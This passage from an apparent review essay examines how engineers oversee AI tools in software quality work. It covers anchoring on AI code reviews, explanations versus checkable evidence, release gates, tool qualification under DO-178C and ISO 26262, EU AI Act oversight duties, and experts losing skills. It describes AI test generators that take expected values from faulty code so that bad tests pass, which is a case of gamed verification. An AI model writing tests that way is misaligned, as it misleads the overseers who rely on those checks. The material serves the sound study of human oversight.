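There is less evidence from software engineers. Tufano and colleagues found that developers caught no more of the planted problems when they started from an AI review. The researchers recommend using the AI's review only after a manual inspection, which is a sensible inference, but they didn't test that order.

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared two ways of using AI in code review at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed one change that came with an AI review and another for which the AI only answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code well. One worried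 about feeling "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing other problems. The same person proposed a third approach, in which the AI summarises the change and the engineer looks for problems before asking the AI if there are any more.

That proposal seems the most promising, since it still helps people with unfamiliar code but leaves them to search for faults independently. But the study measured people's preferences, not how many defects they found, and people may well prefer an arrangement that makes them miss defects.

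*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes much larger randomised trials at Meta. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, an AI tool drafted a fix. In the first trial, reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt they had to examine the AI's fixes too. Meta then collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens and found no delay in a second trial. The trials measured review time, not missed defects, but they show that a small change in what people see first can affect how thousands of engineers work.

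### Marking the doubtful parts

Another approach is to mark the parts of an AI's output that are most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI-written code under three conditions: no highlighting, highlights on the words the model was least sure of, and highlights on the words a separate model predicted a programmer would change. Only the highlights on predicted changes clearly helped. With them, programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits.

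This makes sense, because a language model can assign a low probability to a word for harmless reasons. It might split the probability between `total` and `order_total` as a variable name, yet assign a very high probability to `> 50`. The study is old and dealt with short completions, so it provides little evidence about how well current models could mark their own weak points. Highlighting could also draw attention away from the unmarked lines, as an AI review can.

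General warnings help much less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial from medical education in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not help. Such a notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one answer more than another.

### Why explanations help in some trials and hurt in others

Explanations are the most disputed remedy for trust that doesn't match a tool's reliability. Cohen and colleagues found a possible harm and a clear benefit in two similarly designed experiments. In each, students answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six.

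On visual puzzles, students who saw AI-written explanations followed 84 per cent of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16 per cent of its wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities instead of explanations corrected 38 per cent of the wrong answers. These differences were not statistically significant. Explanations did far better on logic questions from the American law school admission test.

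| Shown with the AI's answer to a logic question | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students with AI-written explanations outperformed the AI's 60 per cent, and they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

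Other studies are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. People who saw only the AI's predictions already followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer worked quickly but accepted too much and were less accurate. Those who saw relevant passages from the document also worked faster than people with the full text, and did about as well. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes similar earlier research, in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

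The conflict probably arises because an explanation helps when readers can check it against something else in front of them. A logic question contains everything they need to test each step of an argument, in the same language as the explanation. With a visual puzzle, they have to translate the words back into shapes. When an explanation replaces the document, they have nothing to check it against. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this account, since a route drawn through a wall exposed the AI's error and a written list of directions did not.

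This explanation is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues used different models for the two kinds of question, so the logic explanations may have been better. Their participants were students, and none of these experiments involved code. In Kaufman and colleagues' study of AI-written assertions, even accurate comments didn't help programmers, although the code was beside them. Perhaps following what code does takes more work than following an argument in words.

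The safest conclusion for quality engineering is that engineers should ask an AI tool for evidence they can check, such as the relevant sentence of the requirement or a failing test, before asking it for an explanation.

### Tests that carry a claim, a reason and evidence

*Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation* (Enoiu and Feldt, 2026) proposes a way to build such evidence into tests. Each test comes with a short argument that gives the test's goal, the claim it should support, the reason it is needed, and the evidence a reviewer can inspect.

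They illustrate it with software that shuts down a reactor when a reading leaves its safe range. One test enters a value just below the lower limit, which should trigger a shutdown. The claim is that the software shuts the reactor down below the limit, the reason for the test is that such programs often go wrong at limits, and the evidence is the written requirement and a log of the run. Another test combines a value near the limit with two fault signals, a case the specification doesn't cover. The reason for this test is experience with a related project, and the evidence is that project's defect history. Without the argument, a reviewer might think the test's values were arbitrary and delete it.

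The same format would have exposed the bad test of the shop's discount. The table compares it with a good one.

| Part | Test based on the requirement | Test based on the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Check the discount at its limit | Check the discount at its limit |
| Claim | An order of exactly €50 costs €45 | An order of exactly €50 costs €50 |
| Reason | The requirement says "€50 or more" | The code changes its behaviour at €50 |
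| Evidence | The sentence in the requirement and a log of the run | The current code and a log of the run |

Both tests pass on the code they came with. Both arguments also sound reasonable until the last row, which shows that the faulty test takes its expected price from the code it is supposed to check.

Neff recommends that engineers who use AI-generated test plans similarly ask what requirement a test verifies, what assumptions it depends on, and what would happen if they removed it. An engineer who can't answer these questions probably shouldn't rely on the test.

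Enoiu and Feldt have not yet evaluated their template, and they acknowledge that AI can produce plausible but unsupported arguments. A reviewer who reads the claim and the reason but never opens the requirement would be in much the same position as the people who saw an AI's explanation without the document. The tool should therefore link to the exact sentence or log entry it relies on, so that reviewers can check the evidence in a few seconds.

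## What governance adds: responsibility, approval and tool qualification

A team can measure an AI tool's error rate and still not know whether to release. Suppose the online shop has checked 300 results from its AI test generator and found no failures, so the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Someone must still decide whether that risk is acceptable for the checkout page in the week before Christmas, who may release a change that a check has blocked, and whether the 300 results still count after the vendor updates the model. Governance is the set of rules that assign these decisions, together with the records of how people made them.

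### Owners, gates and records

The most basic rule is that one named person accepts the remaining risk. At the shop, this should be someone with the power to delay the release, such as the head of the checkout team, rather than whichever engineer is on duty. In a survey of 101 quality and technology leaders in the United States, reported by DQ Channels, 37 per cent of companies had AI running in production with no named function responsible for its quality. The survey was about AI in general, not testing tools, and QualiZeal, which helped to run it, sells products that address the problem.

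A release gate makes a rule harder to forget. Atomic Object's client team, which had no such gate, agreed to keep asking people to look at risky changes but stopped under pressure to deliver.

Because checks raise false alarms, a gate also needs a rule for overriding it. The gate won't stop authors in a hurry if they can override the check on their own changes, but if nobody can override it, one broken test may hold up an urgent security fix. A reasonable compromise is to let someone other than the author override the check with a written reason, and to review these reasons every month, since a check that people override every week is probably wrong or badly explained.

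Engineers also need the power to hold a release even when every check has passed. This matters more with AI tools, because a summary can show no failures while omitting tests that never ran. Approvers who have to justify every refusal to an impatient manager, but never an approval, will soon start approving releases by default.

An independent second check protects against a mistake in the first, but applying it everywhere takes a lot of resources. In *If Safety Is on the Line*, Kovalova (2026) would reserve it for controls whose failure would have the worst consequences. Examples of independent checks include testing a requirement both in simulation and on real hardware, and combining a tool that analyzes the code with one that monitors it as it runs. Two AI reviewers that rely on the same mistaken comment are not independent.

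Teams need to keep every version of the AI model, its instructions and its settings, as they already do with their code. Even that may not be enough when the model runs on the vendor's computers. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) repeated some AI code reviews after about three months, using the same model name, and the model reported far fewer problems. Kwon describes the drop as threefold, although the figures given suggest it was nearer twofold. Kwon could explain only part of the drop and had no way to find out whether the vendor had changed the model behind the name.

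An audit log records who approved a change, on what evidence and with which version of the tool, but not how carefully they made the decision. After a failure, the team can use the log in an incident review to work out why each check missed the fault and whether the approver could realistically have caught it. The team can then add the fault to its collection of planted defects.

### A short record for each tool

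Kovalova, who runs a software quality company, combines several of these ideas in a "tool confidence packet", a short five-part document for any tool that affects safety decisions. The table shows how the shop might fill one in for its test generator.

| Part of the packet | Entry for the shop's AI test generator |
|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Writes tests of prices and discounts from the written requirements. Does not decide unclear points, such as whether delivery counts towards the €50. |
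| Version and update rules | One fixed model version, with no automatic updates. |
| Validation | Must catch the faulty `> 50` discount and other planted faults. Must report a missing requirement instead of guessing. |
| Known failures and how to spot them | Sometimes copies the expected price from the code. The sign is a test that cites no requirement. |
| Ownership, escalation and rollback | The head of the checkout team decides. If results look wrong, the team returns to the previous version or writes the tests by hand. |

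Kovalova also sets out three points at which people must make decisions. At a release gate, the team specifies what needs a person's approval and what evidence that person must examine. At a change gate, an event such as a model update triggers a deeper review. At an incident gate, the team decides what would make it stop shipping, return to an earlier version or run more checks.

The packet is practical advice from experience, and Kovalova reports no trial of it. Its main strength is that it requires someone to write down the tool's limits before a deadline gives the team a reason to ignore them. However, a team can complete all five parts without running the validation the packet describes, which is its main weakness.

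### When a tool needs formal qualification

Aviation and the car industry have much stricter rules. Tool qualification is documented evidence that a team can rely on a tool for a stated use. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, a team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, lists what the evidence must show.

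The rule applies to each use of a tool, not to the tool in general. A compiler translates engineers' code into a program the computer can run, so a faulty compiler could add a fault to the aircraft. Yet the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by a user group for these standards, lists compilers among the tools that aerospace projects typically don't qualify. The team's tests of the finished program verify the compiler's output. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), however, uses the compiler as an example of a tool that needs qualification in safety-critical work. Under DO-178C, the need for qualification depends on whether other checks would reveal the compiler's mistakes.

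If a tool must be qualified, the amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous a software failure would be. The table shows the qualification levels for level A software, the most critical category. It is based on a summary by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the aerospace industry.

| What the tool does, with nobody verifying its output | What could go wrong | Qualification level |
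|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | It could add a fault | TQL-1 |
| Performs a check, and the team drops a different check because of it | It could miss a fault that the other check would have caught | TQL-4 |
| Performs a check, and the team drops only the manual version of that check | It could miss a fault | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5 the team can treat the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was built, which makes this the most realistic level for a language model.

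Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains why a tool faces stricter requirements when a team uses it to justify dropping a check other than the one the tool performs. DO-178C relies on successive checks to catch errors, so a team that removes one needs more confidence in those that remain. At TQL-4, the team must therefore have a description of everything the tool does, including some detail of its architecture, and evidence that the tool matches that description. It is hard to see how anyone could provide this for a general-purpose language model.

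Monperrus proposes letting AI agents replace most human code review. An aircraft manufacturer could use an AI reviewer as an extra check without qualifying it. But if the manufacturer dropped a required human review because the AI reviewer seemed good enough, it would have to justify relying on the AI, and strong average results would not be sufficient.

### One test generator, classified twice

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, leads to a similar result by a different method. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe how they apply it. For each use of a tool, they consider whether a failure could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave one undetected. If neither is possible, the tool has no impact (TI1). Otherwise it has an impact (TI2), and they look for measures elsewhere in the process that would prevent or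 detect each possible failure.

The standard grades confidence in those measures as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or anything lower (TD3). Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains that, for a tool with an impact, these grades lead to tool confidence levels TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively. A tool with no impact is always TCL1. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification.

Suppose a car must brake automatically when an obstacle is 10 metres away or less. The programmer writes `distance < 10`, so the car doesn't brake at exactly 10 metres. An AI test generator reads this code and writes a test that expects no braking at 10 metres. The test passes, and the fault stays in the car.

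The generator only writes tests, so it cannot put a fault into the braking software, but its tests can miss one. This makes it TI2 whether or not an expert reviews the tests. Review can change only the confidence that someone will detect the generator's mistakes.

| | No expert review | Expert review, with no evidence that it works | Expert review, with good evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
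| Impact | TI2 | TI2 | TI2 |
| Confidence in detecting the tool's errors | TD3 | TD3, or TD2 at best | TD1 |
| Tool confidence level | TCL3 | TCL3 or TCL2 | TCL1 |
| Qualification needed? | Yes | Yes | No |

The aviation rules have much the same effect. The team need not qualify the generator if experts independently verify the tests and confirm that they serve the purpose of the work the generator replaces. Otherwise, the team must qualify it to at least TQL-5.

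Both teams in the last two columns employ an expert to approve the tests, so a manager could easily miss the difference between them. But the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised only 49 per cent of incorrect assertions. If 20 of 1,000 generated tests had wrong expected results, reviewers like these would leave about 10 in place, so it would be difficult to have high confidence in the tests they approved.

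The team could get the missing evidence by planting errors. If someone mixed 30 wrong tests in with sound ones and the reviewers caught all 30, the team could be fairly confident that the reviewers would miss no more than about 2 of the 20.

Reviewing each test would still not reveal a missing one. Wildmoser and colleagues look for failures systematically by combining each of a tool's outputs with words such as "too few" and "wrong". For the generator, "wrong" gives the bad test at 10 metres, which a reviewer might catch by reading it, and "too few" gives no test at 10 metres. To catch the missing test, the team needs another measure, such as a list that links every limit in the requirements to a test.

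Siemens, which sells qualified electronics design tools, warns in *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* that TD1 is hard for a vendor to claim without sufficient evidence. Some vendors justify it by assuming the customer follows a prescribed process with particular checks. If the customer's process differs even slightly, the certificate no longer applies. A vendor of an AI test generator might similarly assume "expert review", leaving the customer responsible for providing a review that works.

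### When the model changes

Qualification fits badly with tools that change often. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that each new version needs qualifying again, which is slow and expensive. Siemens dismisses certificates that claim to cover all future versions. In its view, the team must at least reconsider the classification for each new version and may need a new certificate.

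A team could keep an old model for years, but it would miss improvements and might lose access when the vendor withdraws the model. It may be better to leave the model unqualified and have a reliable checker review its output. The checker can be a person or a simpler tool that rarely changes, such as a proof checker that accepts or rejects AI-written proofs. The team then has to justify its confidence in the checker, but can update the model more freely.

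A railway project uses both kinds of check. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), a language model helps turn the specifications of the European Train Control System into formal rules, and a conventional program called a solver checks whether the data satisfy them. The solver can't check whether the rules match the meaning of the specifications, so a person has to review the rules.

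The project specifies this review in unusual detail. For each kind of AI-written material, a table lists the reviewer, the document to check it against, and the grounds for rejection. For example, a reviewer compares a draft rule with the relevant clause of the specification and rejects it if it is broader or narrower than the clause or uses the wrong units. These instructions are much easier to follow and audit than a general request for human oversight.

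### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. This requirement is probably the weakest part of the rule, because general warnings have done little to help people recognise wrong answers. The power to reject an output is more useful if the person has enough time and information to use it.

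Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law unevenly divides responsibility for this bias between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The provider has to enable users to be aware of the bias, but the organisation sets their workloads and deadlines. A well-designed warning is unlikely to help an engineer who has to approve 40 more changes that morning.

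Most AI testing tools appear to fall outside Article 14. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is on a separate list in the Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, specifically excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendment, illustrate the distinction with gas appliances. AI that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that just plans when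 to heat the house is not, because its failure would lead only to discomfort or higher bills.

The draft guidelines treat a safety component as part of the regulated product, so a test generator that stays on the developers' computers would normally be outside the rule, even if it tests the software for a gas boiler. This could be disputed, because the amendment extends "safety component" to AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. That might include a generator that leaves a dangerous fault undetected.

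An AI tool that evaluates engineers is more likely to be high-risk under the Act than one that evaluates their code. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. A company that used AI to score its human reviewers on how many bad changes they approved could therefore come under Article 14, even if its AI code reviewer did not.

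None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The date for the listed uses was originally 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes.

Under the standards on tool qualification, an engineering team can avoid qualifying a tool by reliably verifying its output. But human review does not change a safety component's legal classification as high-risk, which depends on its purpose, the consequences of failure and the kind of assessment the product needs. Once a component is classified as high-risk, human oversight is one of the legal requirements.

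### The objection to compulsory sign-off

Critics argue that compulsory human approval can shift blame without improving decisions. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

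Suppose an engineer has to approve 60 AI-written changes a day, and checking each one properly takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 15 hours. If a faulty change reaches customers, the log will show the engineer's name, although the manager who set the workload made the failure likely.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making flawed algorithms easier to justify. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert, Walter, similarly criticises people who treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

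One reply is that these are arguments against bad sign-offs, which companies can improve. For example, Vercel's reviewers raised security concerns about a larger share of high-risk changes once they no longer had to review low-risk ones. However, they still approved one change that caused an incident.

Rules can also correct bad incentives. A developer may skip a worthwhile test because colleagues would bear most of the loss from a failure. A gate that requires the test prevents this without scapegoating anyone for a later failure.

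Green's remedy is for institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. This is close to what ISO 26262 requires before a team can claim high confidence in its review. It answers the objection better than a promise to try harder, because the organisation must show that the approver can do the job before relying on the approval.

A company may still want a signature when the approver is unlikely to find more defects, because someone has to accept the risk on its behalf. The company should then state that this is the signature's purpose, get it from someone senior enough to refuse the release, and not count it as another check for defects.

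### An experiment with rules for an AI reviewer

In a September 2026 paper, Kwon tested one kind of governance directly, using rules for an AI reviewer rather than for people. Kwon gave a language model a long written protocol that required it to examine a file's design, security, interfaces and maintainability, then challenge its own findings. Kwon compared this with a short instruction to find all the design and security defects.

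In the first experiment, the model reviewed five files in which a quality engineer had found eight problems. It fully identified two of them with the protocol and none with the short instruction. But it did both reviews in the same session, and whoever graded the results knew which instructions had produced them. Kwon therefore repeated the comparison three times in separate sessions, with a grader that didn't know. Across the three runs, the model found 6 of a possible 24 problems with the protocol and 5 with the short instruction.

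Kwon then designed a larger test and decided in advance how to judge it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed files with 16 known defects, along with some corrected files for comparison. The test had 184 runs, and in each one the model used either the protocol or a single sentence. The table shows the change in the share of defects found, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

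| What counts as finding a defect | Protocol instead of one sentence | Larger model instead of smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial identification (the main measure) | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) |
| Full identification only | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) |

On the main measure, the protocol seems to have made the reviews slightly worse. The criteria did not assign a verdict to that outcome, so the formal result was "cannot decide". When only full identifications counted, using the larger model clearly helped, but using the protocol did not. Another 184 runs with older models also showed no advantage for the protocol.

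This is good evidence against assuming that a longer set of rules makes an AI reviewer more thorough. The protocol was about 54 kilobytes long and the alternative was one sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol's structure or its length was the problem. The models all came from one company, and four of the 16 defects were so hard that the reviewers almost never found them. The experiment also had no human approvers, named owners or release gates, so it can't show whether those improve software.

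In the same paper, Kwon gave two models a task based on a real incident, with a secondary duty that was easy to miss. The models missed it in all six runs, and neither written reminders nor instructions to check their own work helped. In the original incident, an inspection of the project's files, outside the model, revealed the mistake. One task is limited evidence, but it fits the argument for enforcing an important rule with a gate as well as writing it into the AI's instructions.

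### Justified trust or compliance

Governance can justify more trust in a tool if it changes what people check or gives them better evidence. An encouraging example is Google's rule that every change to its web server must come with tests. The rule changed the engineers' daily work, and the number of emergency releases then fell. A rule that only adds a signature does not change the software, although it may help to establish later who was responsible.

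Tool qualification comes closest to justifying trust, because its requirements depend on whether anything else would catch the tool's errors. It can still become a formality if a team claims that its experts would catch these errors but never tests the claim. The evidence for named owners, audit logs and confidence packets is weaker. They are sensible and take fairly little effort, but there seem to be no controlled comparisons of defect rates with and without them.

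A company can at least test its approval process by planting defects. If the approver regularly lets them through, the company should give that person more time or better evidence, or stop treating the approval as a safeguard.

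## Whether experts keep the skill to judge the tool

An approver who catches planted defects this year may miss them in five years if an AI tool takes over the work that taught them to recognise defects. Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants where computers were replacing people who controlled the machinery by hand.

### Bainbridge's argument

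Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then watches the automatic system and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that this job takes away the practice people need to do it.

Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of only monitoring may keep overshooting, as an inexperienced operator does. Yet operators mostly take over when the plant is behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than usual.

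Monitoring is also hard. Even motivated people can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants depended on skills the next generation would not have. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. The paper explains how skill could decline, but it contains few measurements and doesn't establish how much skill is lost.

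The same thing could happen to a tester at the online shop who used to design the tests for every new offer. To test the discount, the tester had to list what could go wrong, such as an order of exactly €50, or a customer who gets the discount on a €55 order and then returns a €10 item. When the list was incomplete, the tester learned what was missing from customers' complaints.

When an AI tool proposes 40 tests for a tester to approve, the hard part is noticing a missing test, such as one for returns. But the tester no longer practises listing the tests that are needed, and after a year or two may also know less about how returns work. A new colleague who has only ever approved tests may never have learned to make such a list.

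A more accurate tool makes it harder for engineers to keep the skill to judge it, because they must be more selective about overruling it and see fewer errors to learn from.

Plant operators may have only seconds to act, but testers can usually hold the release and investigate. They don't have that time when a fault is already overcharging customers.

### Losing a skill: evidence from colonoscopy

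The best evidence on whether experts lose their skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

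The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

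Other explanations are harder to rule out. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the centres introduced it. That difference could be chance, but it is weak evidence that something besides unaided skill had changed.

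A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the detection rates in each study. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only changes within a row are comparable.

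| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

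Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may be temporary, because the doctors still had AI on other days. If so, the doctors may have looked less carefully without losing their skill. Even a temporary effect would matter to a software team, whose engineers may switch between working with and without AI several times a day.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a third study, in which doctors at one centre showed no decline in unaided detection over three years and the best detectors improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the original study. Their description seems right, since one study found a decline and two did not.

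### Never acquiring a skill: evidence from programmers

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

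According to Anthropic, the programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Reviewers of AI-written code need much the same skill. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

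The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice. Those with AI scored 89 per cent on a coding task, compared with 69 per cent for those without, but 41 per cent on a quiz about the task, compared with 53 per cent. Two days later the quiz scores were 39 and 52 per cent, so the students with AI had learned less in the first place and did not forget any faster.

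Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and found large differences.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
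| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may just have been keener to learn. The third row is still a concern for quality engineering, because the programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to find their mistakes did worst.

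### Security knowledge that developers did not use

An engineer can also have a skill and fail to use it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI agent. They conclude that developers who use AI think about security less while code is being written and more when they review it.

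None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first instructions to the agent, although they had just been talking about it. One passage of the paper puts the number who left it out at 12. Only two developers noticed a security problem that the task description had not mentioned. One saw that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack the developer had not considered. Years of experience did not reliably predict who would notice a problem.

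When a programmer at the shop writes the page for past orders, they have to write the line that fetches an order, and may wonder whether this customer is allowed to see it. If an agent writes that line, the question comes up only in review, if at all.

The study can't show that AI caused the omissions, because it had no developers working without AI, and programmers often neglected security before these tools existed. But if developers know about a risk and forget to mention it, more training may not help much. A standing instruction to the agent, or a security check at the release gate, would not depend on developers remembering the risk.

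### When a lost skill matters

Some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the change in colonoscopy "skill reallocation", because doctors who put less effort into spotting growths can put more into examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They consider this reallocation unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

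Something similar may be happening in software. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of 13 junior developers, 12 described no longer asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and architecture, which matter more to a release decision. But most felt they learned less deeply with AI. The shop's tester came to understand returns by designing tests for them, and may find it hard to keep that judgement after giving up the work.

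The way people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was structured to support learning. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77 per cent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 per cent of the structured group.

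The gains from AI may also outweigh the losses. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers now work on parts of software they used to avoid, though others worry about losing the deeper skills they need to criticise code. Suppose an engineer once caught 60 of every 100 faults alone, now catches 75 with AI, but has slipped to 50 without it. If AI is available for a share *a* of the work, the engineer catches more faults than before when

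75*a* + 50(1 − *a*) > 60

which is true when *a* is above 40 per cent. Most teams would pass that test easily. But some of the 75 are faults that only the engineer notices, so that number may fall too as the engineer's skill declines.

A company might not notice if using AI kept its experts from learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show people applying the skills they have, but not whether they are forming new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the experiments so far are too short and small to establish that.

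### Remedies for skill loss

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it, but they cite no trial of this. The Polish results are a reason for caution, because doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they worked without AI in 47 per cent of examinations after its introduction.

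One reason may be that routine work provides little feedback, since a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out that day. Bainbridge argued that useful knowledge develops only through use and feedback. A software team could get both from its collection of planted defects. Each month, engineers would review a few changes without AI and then see which faults they had missed. Their scores would also show whether their skills were declining.

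Planted defects can't prepare anyone for a kind of fault nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses for extreme situations. For example, a tester might practise listing the ways a new feature could fail instead of memorising old bugs.

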